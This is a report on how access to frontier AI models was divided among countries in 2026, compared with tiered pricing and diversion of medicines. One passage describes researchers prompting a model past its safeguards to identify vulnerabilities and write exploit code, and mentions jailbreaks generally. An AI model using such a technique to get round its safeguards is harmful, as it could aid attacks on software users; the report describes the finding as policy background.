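# Unequal global access to frontier AI: its effects on safety risks and on the legitimacy of international governance

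## How access to frontier AI is divided among countries

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, lead in building them, followed by other American and Chinese companies. Users in some countries get the newest model on the day of its release, while users in others wait, receive a reduced version, or go without. Tiered access is any arrangement that gives groups of countries or users different access to the same model, whether by price, release date, permitted use or outright exclusion.

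Access to frontier AI became a diplomatic issue in 2026, when the US government began to decide which foreigners could use particular American models. Three possible effects of such restrictions are disputed. Users who lose access to a restricted model may switch to one that anyone can download, and the strongest of those are mostly Chinese. Restrictions may keep dangerous capabilities from criminals, or they may leave excluded countries less able to defend themselves. Governments that cannot use the best systems may also see little reason to sign safety agreements drafted by those that can. Drug companies have faced some of the same disputes over charging different countries different prices for the same medicine.

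### Closed and open-weight models

A model's abilities are stored in its weights, the very large set of numbers fixed by training. With a closed model, the weights stay on servers that the provider controls. Users send questions over the internet and get back only the answers, so every use needs the provider's cooperation. The provider can charge for each use, log it, screen it for signs of a cyberattack, refuse it because of where the customer lives, or stop answering altogether. A government with authority over the provider can order any of these things, with almost immediate effect. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received such an order at 5.21 pm on 12 June 2026. It announced the same day that it was switching off its two newest models for every customer.

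The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights as files that anyone with suitable hardware can copy, run and alter. Nobody can recall the weights once they are published, and existing copies keep working even if the developer takes down the download page, goes bankrupt or receives a government order. The developer also loses control of the safeguards that stop the model from helping with harmful tasks, because anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing, and no provider is monitoring the requests.

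Two of the best-known open-weight model families, Kimi and Qwen, come from China, and US policy has so far not restricted them. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the White House's framework for testing advanced models applies only to closed models and explicitly does not restrict open ones after their release. The framework also depends on developers' voluntary cooperation, which Washington cannot expect from Chinese companies. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen.

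An organisation that downloads a model can still depend on a provider for access, though. The largest open-weight models need racks of specialised chips to run, and an organisation that cannot buy the chips has to rent time on a provider's.

### Four kinds of tier

Price is the simplest barrier to access. In November 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5.2, its most capable model for cybersecurity and biology research, at $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output (a token is a fragment of a word), and at twice those prices for a faster mode. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists these rates in dollars, with no variation by country and no formula for setting them. The same price is harder for a hospital in Nairobi to afford than for one in Boston, though some developers sell cheaper consumer subscriptions in poorer countries.

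Access to a frontier model can depend on the country a user is in. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reported that in mid-June 2026 no European bank had Anthropic's Mythos, although cybersecurity experts expected the model to speed up attacks on banks. It is less clear who had access later in the year. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, a page on the personal website mythos.one, says that as of September 2026 only US organisations could use the next version, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's product page states no such rule, so the claim deserves little weight until someone confirms it.

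Vetted access means release only to organisations that the developer or a government has approved. Security teams can apply for Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, and biologists can apply through a parallel scheme for the life sciences. The general public gets Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an intermediate option, introduced in August 2026, that lets Anthropic's business customers have Mythos 5 scan their own code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot give the model their own instructions.

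Chip controls restrict access to the machines that train and run both types of model. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a US licence to send advanced AI chips to most buyers in Brazil, one of five countries newly covered by the requirement.

A single buyer can face several tiers of restriction. A Brazilian bank that wants Mythos 5.2 has to pass Anthropic's vetting and then pay the dollar price. If it wants to run an open-weight model on its own advanced American chips instead, its supplier needs an export licence.

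### The diffusion rule of 2025

In January 2025, at the end of Joe Biden's presidency, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, published the AI diffusion rule. The rule covered the sale of advanced AI chips and where companies could store the weights of the most advanced closed models. It divided countries into three groups (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A small set of close US allies faced almost no restrictions, while countries under a US arms embargo, including China, faced the strictest ones. All other countries were subject to licences and limits on how much computing power each could import.

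According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the rule sorted countries by perceived risk. Its controls on model weights covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The law firm Steptoe estimated that this much computing would cost about $70 million, and no model had reached the threshold when the firm wrote. According to Steptoe, most critics objected to the rule's treatment of the middle group of countries, arguing that it would push undecided countries towards China and spoil American cloud and chip companies' plans to invest in those countries.

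In May 2025 Donald Trump's administration announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three groups, and would replace it with something simpler. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the replacement remained unsettled, and BIS formally rescinded most of the old rule, including its category for model weights, only in November 2026. The diffusion rule was a public document, so an official in Jakarta or Nairobi could look up the country's group, read the conditions for that group, and lobby to change them.

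### Project Glasswing

The next division arose in early April 2026, when the company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software, and kept it off general sale. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations so that they could repair their code before attackers had anything comparable. Most were American businesses. Newswav's *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* names Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks.

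On 2 June, after the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, Anthropic announced about 150 further members in more than 15 countries. It did not name them. The Financial Times obtained a list of countries from a person familiar with the matter, which Capital Brief repeats: Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea. According to the same report, NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access. India is the only country on the list that is not rich, and none of the countries is in Africa or Latin America. However, the list has only 15 countries, so at least one is missing.

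Anthropic published reasons for its choices, whereas most of the access decisions that followed came without any. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and for most members the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each member also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. These criteria do not mention nationality, but they favour certain countries because the firms that maintain the world's widely used code are concentrated in a few places. A country whose power stations run on imported software gets repairs only when the foreign vendor issues them, and its own engineers do not get to use the model. Anthropic says that most of the new members supply critical infrastructure to many more countries than the ones they are based in, and that it intends to extend the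 programme's geographical reach much further.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. It sold Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, worldwide, and offered Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to trusted Glasswing partners. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order did not cover Americans living abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

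Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The department published no criterion for imposing the controls, and Anthropic says the letter it received gave no details of the security concern. Publicly, the administration cited the danger that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models by using unusual instructions to get around their safeguards.

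Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several of them, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the exploit. If that is right, the order withheld from foreigners something they could already get elsewhere. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake, but it named the models it used, so others can repeat the comparison. The government has not published a technical case for the order.

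The US government withdrew the order in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter, quoted by Fortune (2026), that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that these partners were more than 100 companies and federal agencies, all in the United States. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, after Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day. Use of Chinese models rose in the meantime, for reasons that remain in dispute.

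Foreign members of Glasswing did not regain access to Mythos at the same time. On 30 June Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the government over its international partners. A day later a European Commission spokesman said that the EU looked forward to more intensive talks about getting Mythos and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. This seems to conflict with the earlier report that ENISA already had access, though perhaps the directive interrupted an arrangement that had barely begun. According to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), the Commerce Department can still withdraw access again when it sees fit.

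### "Trusted partners"

G7 leaders met at Evian, France, while the directive was in force. Three diplomats told Rose and colleagues that delegates there had discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban on foreigners. Most of these discussions were with Lutnick, on the margins of the opening dinner. One of the diplomats said the partners could be countries or companies, which suggests that the idea was still at an early stage. Nobody expected a statement, and no criteria emerged. Outside the G7, Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that strategic partners should be part of the process, so that they would apply similar standards instead of having controls "imposed" on them.

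On 26 June OpenAI introduced its GPT-5.6 models, which it had planned to make generally available immediately. At the government's request, it first released them to a small group of trusted partners whose participation it had shared with officials. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that there were around 20 of these customers and that the government approved each one. OpenAI objected in its announcement that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them. The government cleared a broad launch 12 days later, on 8 July. Neither OpenAI nor the government publicly explained how the first partners had qualified.

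The legal background to all this was already in place. On 2 June, ten days before the directive, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) reproduces in full. The order has the following parts:

- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The test is a classified measurement of their abilities in cyberattack and defence.
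- Developers may give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to anyone else.
- Developers and officials together choose the "trusted partners" who then get the model early. The stated purposes are secure innovation and the protection of critical infrastructure.
- All of this is voluntary, and the order disclaims any authority for a compulsory licence.

The order gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of infrastructure operators that should get help, and does not mention allied governments or foreign organisations.

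Officials finished the detailed framework in August and went through it at the White House on 4 August with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia (Fortune, 2026). The administration does not plan to publish it. People briefed on the text told Axios that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art capabilities" and "national security risks" but does not clearly define either term. They also could not tell whether a foreign government could become a trusted partner. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director confirmed the agency's central role in the testing but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026). By September, companies were eager to join the programme but did not know who belonged to it, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*.

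Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration now has what is in effect a licensing power, because it sets the standards, picks the early users and decides the release date. The Center is an advocacy group opposed to the administration, but there is other evidence for its claim. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, relays a CNBC report that Anthropic's Glasswing list and OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, both need government approval. The White House says companies take part in the arrangement by choice, which is formally correct. But a developer that has watched the government shut down a competitor's product within a day of asking may not feel it has much choice, and OpenAI did change its launch plans two weeks after the directive.

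The secrecy matters to other countries as much as the compulsion. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown whether the framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center's article, so the two are one critic's view. No public change to the framework or the partner list has come to light since. Anthropic said in August that it was still enlarging Glasswing in collaboration with the US government, but it has not published how many organisations outside the United States now have a Mythos-class model, or where they are.

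### The chip rule of November 2026

The most recent measure is a rule on chip exports that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released on 15 November and put into effect four days later. Its two main provisions are licence requirements. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS considers that buyers there might pass them on to China. They also need one, anywhere in the world, for chips that they know will go into a data centre serving companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country, if the computing power offered to those companies passes a threshold. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure that US export rules use, or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry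 and Security, 2026) states that the aim is to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad what they may not import. It also states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release.

None of the five countries is on the Financial Times's list of Glasswing members. Their governments can at least contest the rule, which names them, gives diversion as the reason, and is open to public comment until 19 January 2027. The White House has still not published its framework for the models themselves.

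The rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States and their subsidiaries, which can still receive the chips in all five countries without a licence if the exporter reports the sale. This exemption will probably shape the rule's practical effect, because an American cloud company can keep filling a data centre in Malaysia while a Malaysian competitor waits for a US licence. If local users then run an open-weight model on machines rented from the American company, the company can end the lease, even though nobody can withdraw the model from them.

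## What selling medicines at different prices did for access

Anthropic charges one price worldwide for Mythos 5.2, but drug companies sometimes charge different prices in different countries. Since about 2001, several of them have sold HIV and malaria medicines in Africa for a fraction of the European price, a practice economists call differential or tiered pricing. Frontier models and new medicines are both very expensive to develop and comparatively cheap to supply to one more customer. Medicines have the longer record, so economists can trace who received the low prices, where some of the cheap packs ended up, and what companies did when a competitor arrived. The comparison is limited because drug companies lowered prices in poor countries to sell more there, while most of the AI tiers of 2026 kept a model from people who were willing to pay for it.

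### Why one medicine has two prices

Research and development makes up roughly 30% of the total cost of a new medicine, according to *Differential Pricing for Pharmaceuticals* (Danzon and Towse, 2003). That figure includes the return that investors could have earned elsewhere during the 8 to 12 years of development. The company pays this cost once, however many countries buy the medicine, and spends most of the money before the first sale. Each additional packet usually costs very little to make, and any sale above that cost helps pay for the research. The company therefore wants to make the sale as long as it doesn't lower the price that richer customers pay.

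Suppose a medicine costs 2 per unit to make. At a price of P, a rich country buys 100 − P units and a poor country buys 100 − 5P, so nobody in the poor country buys at a price of 20 or more. A seller that can set separate prices solves two separate problems:

- In the rich country its profit is (P − 2)(100 − P), which is highest at a price of 51. It sells 49 units and earns 2,401.
- In the poor country its profit is (P − 2)(100 − 5P), which is highest at a price of 11. It sells 45 units and earns 405.

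With separate prices, the seller earns 2,806 in total. If it had to charge one price everywhere, it would have to go below 20 to sell anything in the poor country, and the best price in that range, about 17.67, would earn only 1,473 from both countries together. It would earn more by charging 51 and selling nothing in the poor country. Separate prices therefore give the poor country 45 units without raising the rich country's price, which is 51 in both cases. They also earn the seller an extra 405, which can determine whether the medicine is developed at all. Research costing 2,600 would pay for itself with two prices but lose money with one.

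The general rule behind this comes from a 1927 article on taxation by Frank Ramsey. It uses the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If c is the unit cost and E the elasticity in a given market, the Ramsey price satisfies

(P − c) / P = k / E

where k is the same number in every market. The mark-up is thus inversely proportional to the elasticity. Ramsey's problem was how to raise a fixed sum while discouraging as few worthwhile purchases as possible, and the answer is to put the smallest mark-up on the buyers who would drop out fastest. Those buyers are usually the poorer ones, so the efficient prices also look fair.

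A profit-maximising monopolist follows the same formula with k equal to 1. In the example, the elasticity is 1.04 at the rich country's price and 1.22 at the poor country's, which gives mark-ups of 96% and 82% of the price. Under Ramsey's rule, k is only large enough to cover the fixed costs. If the research had cost about 1,796, a k of one quarter would be enough. The price would be 21.6 in the rich country and 5.6 in the poor country, which would buy 72 units instead of the 45 it buys at the monopolist's price. An unregulated monopolist therefore charges the rich country more than the poor one, as Ramsey's rule recommends, but sets both prices too high.

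Economists disagree about how much too high medicine prices are. Danzon and Towse expect rival medicines to enter the market until profits fall to a normal rate, and they point out that 70% of new medicines do not earn back the average cost of research. Fifteen years later, in *Differential Pricing of Pharmaceuticals*, Danzon (2018) was more cautious, arguing that insured patients hardly notice what a medicine costs, which can let companies earn more than competition would allow unless a regulator holds prices down.

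Fisher and Syed (2012), in *Differential Pricing*, write that differential pricing works only if the seller has market power, can tell richer customers from poorer ones, and can stop the poorer ones from reselling. They also show that separate prices can lower total welfare where a single price would have served both richer and poorer countries. The case for separate prices is strongest where a single price would shut a country out of the market.

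### Parallel trade and external reference pricing

Parallel trade is the resale of a genuine product from a low-price country into a high-price one without the maker's consent. In the example, suppose a share f of the rich country's customers can buy the medicine at 11. If all of them could, they would buy 89 units and the seller would earn 801 from them instead of 2,401. Total profit from both countries is therefore 2,806 − 1,600f. Once f passes 405/1,600, or just over a quarter, the seller would earn more by abandoning the poor country and making 2,401 from the rich one.

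The seller can keep supplying the poor country a little longer by raising the low price to about 13, but once 27% of rich customers have switched, even that is no longer worthwhile. Patients in the poor country therefore face a higher price and then lose their supply, though they did none of the reselling. The calculation also assumes that traders pass the whole discount on to their customers, but Danzon and Towse report that traders usually keep most of it. Rich customers then buy no more than before, which leaves the seller worse off and lowers the threshold to about a fifth.

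Under external reference pricing, a government sets or caps its own price based on prices paid abroad. No goods cross a border, but the effect on the seller can be larger than when they do. If the rich country's government sees the price of 11 and insists on paying the same, every customer there switches to that price at once and profit falls to 1,206. A seller that expects this will never offer the price of 11. According to *Comprehensive taxonomy and worldwide trends in pharmaceutical policies*, reference pricing is the most common way of setting prices for patented medicines, especially in rich countries. Danzon counted every EU member except Sweden and the United Kingdom as using it in 2018, and American politicians have also demanded prices as low as those abroad.

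EU law permits parallel trade between member states, so once a company has sold a medicine anywhere in the EU, distributors may resell it in any other member state. Several studies that Danzon reviews found that companies delayed or skipped launches in the poorer member states rather than accept a low price that would spread to Germany or the Netherlands. Companies keep the right to block medicines that they first sold outside Europe. That distinction determined much of what happened in the best-known case of diverted medicines.

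### HIV medicines diverted to Europe in 2002

In October 2002, newspapers reported that traders had bought three GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) HIV medicines, Combivir, Epivir and Trizivir, at African prices and sold them in Europe. According to McKerrow's *Profiteers undermine preferential pricing and make millions diverting cheap drugs*, GSK had sold 28 shipments to Senegal, Ivory Coast, the Republic of Congo, Togo and Guinea-Bissau for about $3 million, which the company described as cost price. The shipments would have sold for about $18 million in Europe.

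The Washington Post's *HIV Drugs for Africa Diverted to Europe* (2002) led with the $18 million figure, which is the European value of the goods and about six times what the African buyers paid. Dyer's *Cost price drugs for developing countries are found in Belgian pharmacies* (2002) supports that figure. It reported at least three million doses selling for about $5.94 each in Europe, which comes to just under $18 million. Dyer counted three million doses of Combivir alone, while The Advocate (2002) gave about the same total for all three medicines.

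The most alarming figure came from GSK, which told the Washington Post that nearly a quarter of the Combivir meant for African patients had not reached them in the previous year. This is a share of the African supply, so it cannot be compared with the one-quarter threshold in the worked example, which is a share of the rich country's customers. None of these reports gives the diverted packs as a share of GSK's European sales, the figure that would have mattered to the company's decision to stay in Africa.

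The court record differs from the press reports on how much of the medicine was sold under a humanitarian scheme. GSK sued Dowelhurst, a parallel trader that had imported 16 consignments into Britain and sold them to hospitals, and asked for summary judgment, which is a ruling without a full trial. IPKat (2003), a blog on intellectual property law, described the medicines as part of a not-for-profit scheme for French West Africa. However, Mondaq's *When Are Goods First Put on the Market in the EEA?* (2003), a summary of the High Court's ruling of 31 July 2003, attributes only about 1% of the goods to a humanitarian scheme. GSK had sold nearly all the rest to three buyers, Keren, Intermed and Uniworld Uganda, whose agents collected the goods in France. For the humanitarian 1%, GSK produced a contract that forbade use outside Africa, but it produced no such document for the other 99%. One of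 the four medicines in the case, Serevent, was for respiratory disease.

The packs were also a problem for GSK, because they carried a European licence number and nothing on them showed that they were meant for Africa. One appeal judge, quoted in a summary of *Glaxo Group Limited v Dowelhurst Limited, Richard Taylor*, said they "looked like those on the French home market". The High Court ruled for GSK on a single consignment and suggested that companies label such goods as not for resale in Europe, or make the tablets a different colour. In March 2004 the Court of Appeal overturned that ruling and sent all 16 consignments to a full trial. As IPKat (2004) explains, the judges reasoned that a buyer who owns goods may change plans and sell them elsewhere. They also thought it possible that GSK had known and agreed that some of the goods would stay in Europe. No trial judgment has come to light,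 so it is unclear whether Dowelhurst broke the law.

The British case covered only one importer, whose consignments may not be the 28 shipments reported in the newspapers, so it does not show that the whole affair involved ordinary commercial sales. But for the goods the court examined, the popular account of traders plundering a charity scheme is mostly wrong. GSK sold identical packs at very different prices, handed them over in France, and could show a written ban on resale for only 1% of them. A seller could have prevented much of this at little cost.

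GSK stayed in Africa afterwards but took precautions. According to PharmaTimes' *GSK takes step to prevent HIV drug diversion*, it planned separate versions of Combivir and Epivir for its access programmes. In 2003, the EU set up a register for medicines against HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. Companies that sold these medicines to 76 listed countries at 75% below the average rich-country price, or at production cost plus 15%, could put a special logo on the packs, and customs officers would stop those packs from re-entering the EU.

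Nobody appears to have counted how often medicines move from poor countries to rich ones in this way. FDAnews' *UK's NHS linked to African ARV re-export fraud* calls the problem "apparently growing" but gives no number. Danzon judged in 2018 that parallel trade and reference pricing involving poor countries are limited, and that both occur mainly between countries with similar income levels. Vaccines are hardly ever diverted, probably because manufacturers control their distribution closely to keep them safe. The 2002 case was large and real, but it is weak evidence that medicines discounted for poor countries usually end up in Europe.

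### How closely prices follow income

On the whole, companies have not charged poor countries much less for medicines, though they should feel free to do so if leakage from those countries is rare. Danzon and Towse cite a study of 15 HIV medicines in 18 countries between 1995 and 1999, in which the average price was 85% of the US list price and a fifth of the prices were above the US level.

In a much larger later study, *Pharmaceutical Pricing in Emerging Markets*, Danzon, Mulcahy and Towse (2011) collected the prices that manufacturers charged for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria medicines between January 2004 and June 2008. Their pharmacy prices came from a commercial database covering 37 countries. For purchases by aid organisations such as UNICEF and the Global Fund, they used about 23,000 contracts recorded by the World Health Organization (WHO). They then estimated how the price of a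 year's treatment varied with average income, inequality and the number of competitors, comparing each medicine only with itself.

Across all countries, prices were about 2.7% higher where average income was 10% higher. A country with a tenth of the income therefore paid about 54% of the price, which made the medicine more than five times as expensive relative to what people earned. Among low- and middle-income countries alone, the link was weaker, and a country with a tenth of the income paid about 71% of the price. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure than 2.7%, at 4%, which matches a separate estimate for brand-name medicines in pharmacies. The 2015 journal version, also called *Pharmaceutical Pricing in Emerging Markets*, gives 2.7% for all countries and between zero and 1% for the poorer ones. The drug company Eli Lilly funded the research, which makes the result more persuasive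 because it does not flatter the industry.

More recent figures look similar. Danzon's review reports that in 2016 Mexico's prices for patented medicines averaged 94% of Canada's, while those in Norway, a far richer country, averaged 75%. American prices were 3.64 times the median for rich countries, although American income per head was only 1.38 times the median. These comparisons leave out most confidential discounts, so the prices governments pay could follow income more closely than published prices do. *Prices and Affordability of Essential Medicines*, a study of 72 markets in 2022, adjusts for the cost of living and finds that average prices were 5.8 times Germany's in Argentina and less than a fifth of Germany's in Lebanon.

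In 2003 Danzon and Towse called the risk that rich countries would demand the same low price "probably the single most important obstacle" to cheap medicines in poor ones. By 2011 Danzon and colleagues thought this risk was unlikely to explain why medicines weren't cheaper in poorer countries, because parallel trade (reselling medicines across borders) and reference pricing (basing prices on those in other countries) happen mostly among rich countries. They put more weight on inequality within the poorer countries.

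Inequality within a country can raise the price a company charges there. Suppose 10 people would pay up to 100 for a medicine, 90 people would pay up to 10, and each unit again costs 2. At a price of 100, the company sells to the 10 rich people and earns 980. At a price of 10, it sells to everybody and earns 800. It will choose the high price, even though people there would pay only 19 on average. Danzon and colleagues found some support for this among low- and middle-income countries, where each extra point on the Gini index, a measure of inequality from 0 to 100, went with prices about 4% higher. The effect did not appear across the full range of countries, and several of the poorest had no inequality data, so its size is uncertain.

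How medicines were bought affected their price more than income did. An aid organisation that invited competing bids for a brand-name medicine paid 58% of what the same brand cost in a poorer country's pharmacies. A generic, meaning a copy from another manufacturer, cost about 53% of that pharmacy price when sold in pharmacies and about 27% when an aid organisation bought it through bidding. Pharmacy customers often cannot judge the quality of a local generic, so manufacturers compete on their brand names and have little reason to cut prices. The aid organisations accepted only suppliers that met a quality standard, so suppliers competed mainly on price.

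### Tiered prices against generic competition

Before 2000, a year of the standard three-drug treatment for HIV cost up to $10,000, about ten times the average income in the poorest countries. Companies then began to offer tiered prices, and Indian manufacturers began to sell generics in large quantities. Donors funded orders for the generics, and the Doha Declaration of 2001 gave governments clearer legal cover to buy them. Because the two changes came at about the same time, we can compare them as routes to a low price.

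Moon, Jambert and colleagues (2011), in *A win-win solution?*, made that comparison for five groups of medicines. Some of the team worked for Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity that campaigns for generics, but the argument rests mostly on published prices. HIV medicines have the most evidence. In a review of more than 7,000 purchases by developing countries between 2002 and 2007, the tiered price was 23% to 498% higher than the generic price for 15 of 18 medicines. In price lists from 2011, the generic was cheaper for 27 of 30 products. *Affordability of adult HIV/AIDS treatment in developing countries* analyses 64,423 price records from 2003 to 2015, of which 53,111 are for generics, which suggests that buyers responded to the lower prices.

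The price histories of individual products show how companies behaved before and after a competitor appeared.

| Product and company | Tiered price | Competing price | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopinavir/ritonavir for HIV (Abbott), per year | $500 from 2002 | $470 in August 2009 | No change for seven years, then a cut to $440 within weeks of the generic offer |
| Artemether-lumefantrine for malaria (Novartis), per adult course | $2.40 from 2001 | $1.00 for a different combination | No change for five years, then $1.80 after a generic qualified for donor funds and $1.50 after the rival combination arrived |
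| Cycloserine for drug-resistant tuberculosis (Eli Lilly), per capsule | $0.14 in 2001 | $0.59 to $0.78 in 2011 | Lilly stopped production in 2008 and the price more than quadrupled |
| Liposomal amphotericin B for visceral leishmaniasis (Gilead), per vial | $18 in 2009 | $25 in 2008 | The tiered price stayed below the generic |
| Pneumococcal vaccine (GSK), per dose | $7, then $3.50, for the poorest countries | None | Brazil agreed to start at $16, against an estimated production cost of $1 to $3 |

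Novartis had described its $2.40 price as "at-cost". That may have been accurate in 2001, but costs usually fall as production grows, and the company did not lower its price until it had to. Abbott's tiered price, by contrast, was lower than any generic for seven years, which benefited patients in the poorest countries. Moon and colleagues suspect that the low price also kept generic manufacturers out, since Abbott held 80% to 100% of the developing-country market from 2006 to 2008. They offer no direct evidence that Abbott intended this.

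Tiered pricing worked best for tuberculosis and leishmaniasis, probably because the markets were small. WHO's programme for drug-resistant tuberculosis approved fewer than 50,000 treatments between 2000 and 2008. That was too few to keep several factories busy, and a single company that already had a factory could supply them more cheaply than newcomers could. Lilly also taught generic manufacturers how to make its two tuberculosis medicines, so they could take over when it left, though at a higher price. Moon and colleagues conclude that tiers are useful in the short term where demand is small or very uncertain, or where few manufacturers can make the product. They found that competition lowered prices further, and kept lowering them, where many patients need a medicine and several companies can make it.

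AI's closest equivalent to a generic medicine is an open-weight model that does a similar job to a restricted closed one. The match is only partial, because a generic contains the same active ingredient as the original, and regulators can test that it does.

### The defence of tiers and the critics' answer

Danzon and Towse would not accept the generic price as a fair benchmark, because a company that copies a medicine pays for production and distribution but for almost none of the research. If every country bought copies, companies would have no commercial reason to develop new medicines. Tiered pricing avoids this by letting poor countries pay roughly the cost of production while richer countries pay for the research. They also argue that lower prices in poor countries do not raise prices in rich ones. As in the worked example, a company charges the rich country whatever that market will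 bear, and it would charge the same if the poor country did not exist. They cite a simulation in which separate national prices gave four to seven times as many patients access to medicines as a single world price did.

They think the disappointing record shows that governments have not kept markets apart. They want rich countries to ban parallel imports and to stop using poor countries' prices as a reference for their own. Because they doubt that every government would keep a promise to do this, they also propose confidential rebates. A company would sell to wholesalers everywhere at the same list price, then refund part of it directly to the agency that buys for poor patients. This would leave traders no cheap packs to divert and foreign regulators no low price to copy. An independent auditor could confirm the discount.

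Secrecy also has drawbacks. Danzon and Towse acknowledge that a government bargains better when it knows what similar countries pay. Honduras might have used that knowledge in 2006, when it paid about six times as much as Brazil for lopinavir/ritonavir despite having roughly a quarter of Brazil's income per head. Moon and colleagues attribute Brazil's lower price to its larger market and its credible threat of a compulsory licence, which is a government's permission to copy a patented medicine without the owner's consent. After Thailand issued such a licence for the same medicine in January 2007, Abbott cut its price for about 40 middle-income countries from $2,200 to $1,000. Danzon has also become less sure about rebates. The 2018 review warns that American intermediaries may keep part of the rebates they negotiate, and that list prices can rise to offset them.

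The argument about research is also weaker than it appears for the poorest countries. If a tiered price is close to the cost of production, those countries contribute almost nothing to research, and the company loses little when a generic takes over. Danzon and Towse accept this, and would allow compulsory licences if generic manufacturers turned out to have lower costs. But they fear the practice would spread, since nearly every government has too little money to treat all its patients and could plead hardship. The two sides therefore mostly agree about countries like Togo, and disagree about Brazil, Thailand and South Africa, where patients are numerous and often poor but wealthier citizens could pay something towards research.

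Tiered pricing has served those middle-income countries badly. Companies decide which countries belong in each tier and seldom explain how. Bristol-Myers Squibb put the countries of southern Africa, which have the world's highest rates of HIV, in its more expensive group, so they paid $547 a year for atazanavir while other countries, a few of them richer, paid $412. Average income is also a poor guide to what patients can pay in unequal countries. South Africa and Brazil ranked 8th and 10th for inequality among 182 countries, and a price that someone on South Africa's average income could afford is too high for most of the people there who need the medicine. *Evaluating the corporate social responsibility agenda for high-cost novel therapies* also reports the criticism that tiers shift costs to middle-income countries that often do not qualify for donors' help.

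Danzon and Towse propose addressing inequality by tiering prices within countries as well. A public programme would buy at a discount for poor patients only, and everyone else would pay more. This depends on poor patients using the public programme. Moon and colleagues note that more than 70% of the market for tuberculosis medicines in India and the Philippines is private, and that poor rural people may have no public clinic nearby. A discount limited to public hospitals would miss many poor patients. A discount offered through ordinary pharmacies would be hard to confine to the poor, because distributors could sell the discounted packs to wealthier customers at a larger profit.

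Moon and colleagues would normally rely on competition to lower prices and would fund research in other ways, such as prizes or public grants. That would remove the need to sort countries into tiers, but governments would have to agree on how much each should contribute, and WHO's negotiations had not settled this when they wrote. Danzon later gave a rather bleak account of what happens in the meantime. In many middle-income countries, the original company sells to the wealthy at a high price, and local manufacturers sell everyone else a cheaper copy of less certain quality. Danzon thinks this is probably still better for poorer patients than having only the expensive original, provided the copies work.

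## How medicine prices became a question of political legitimacy

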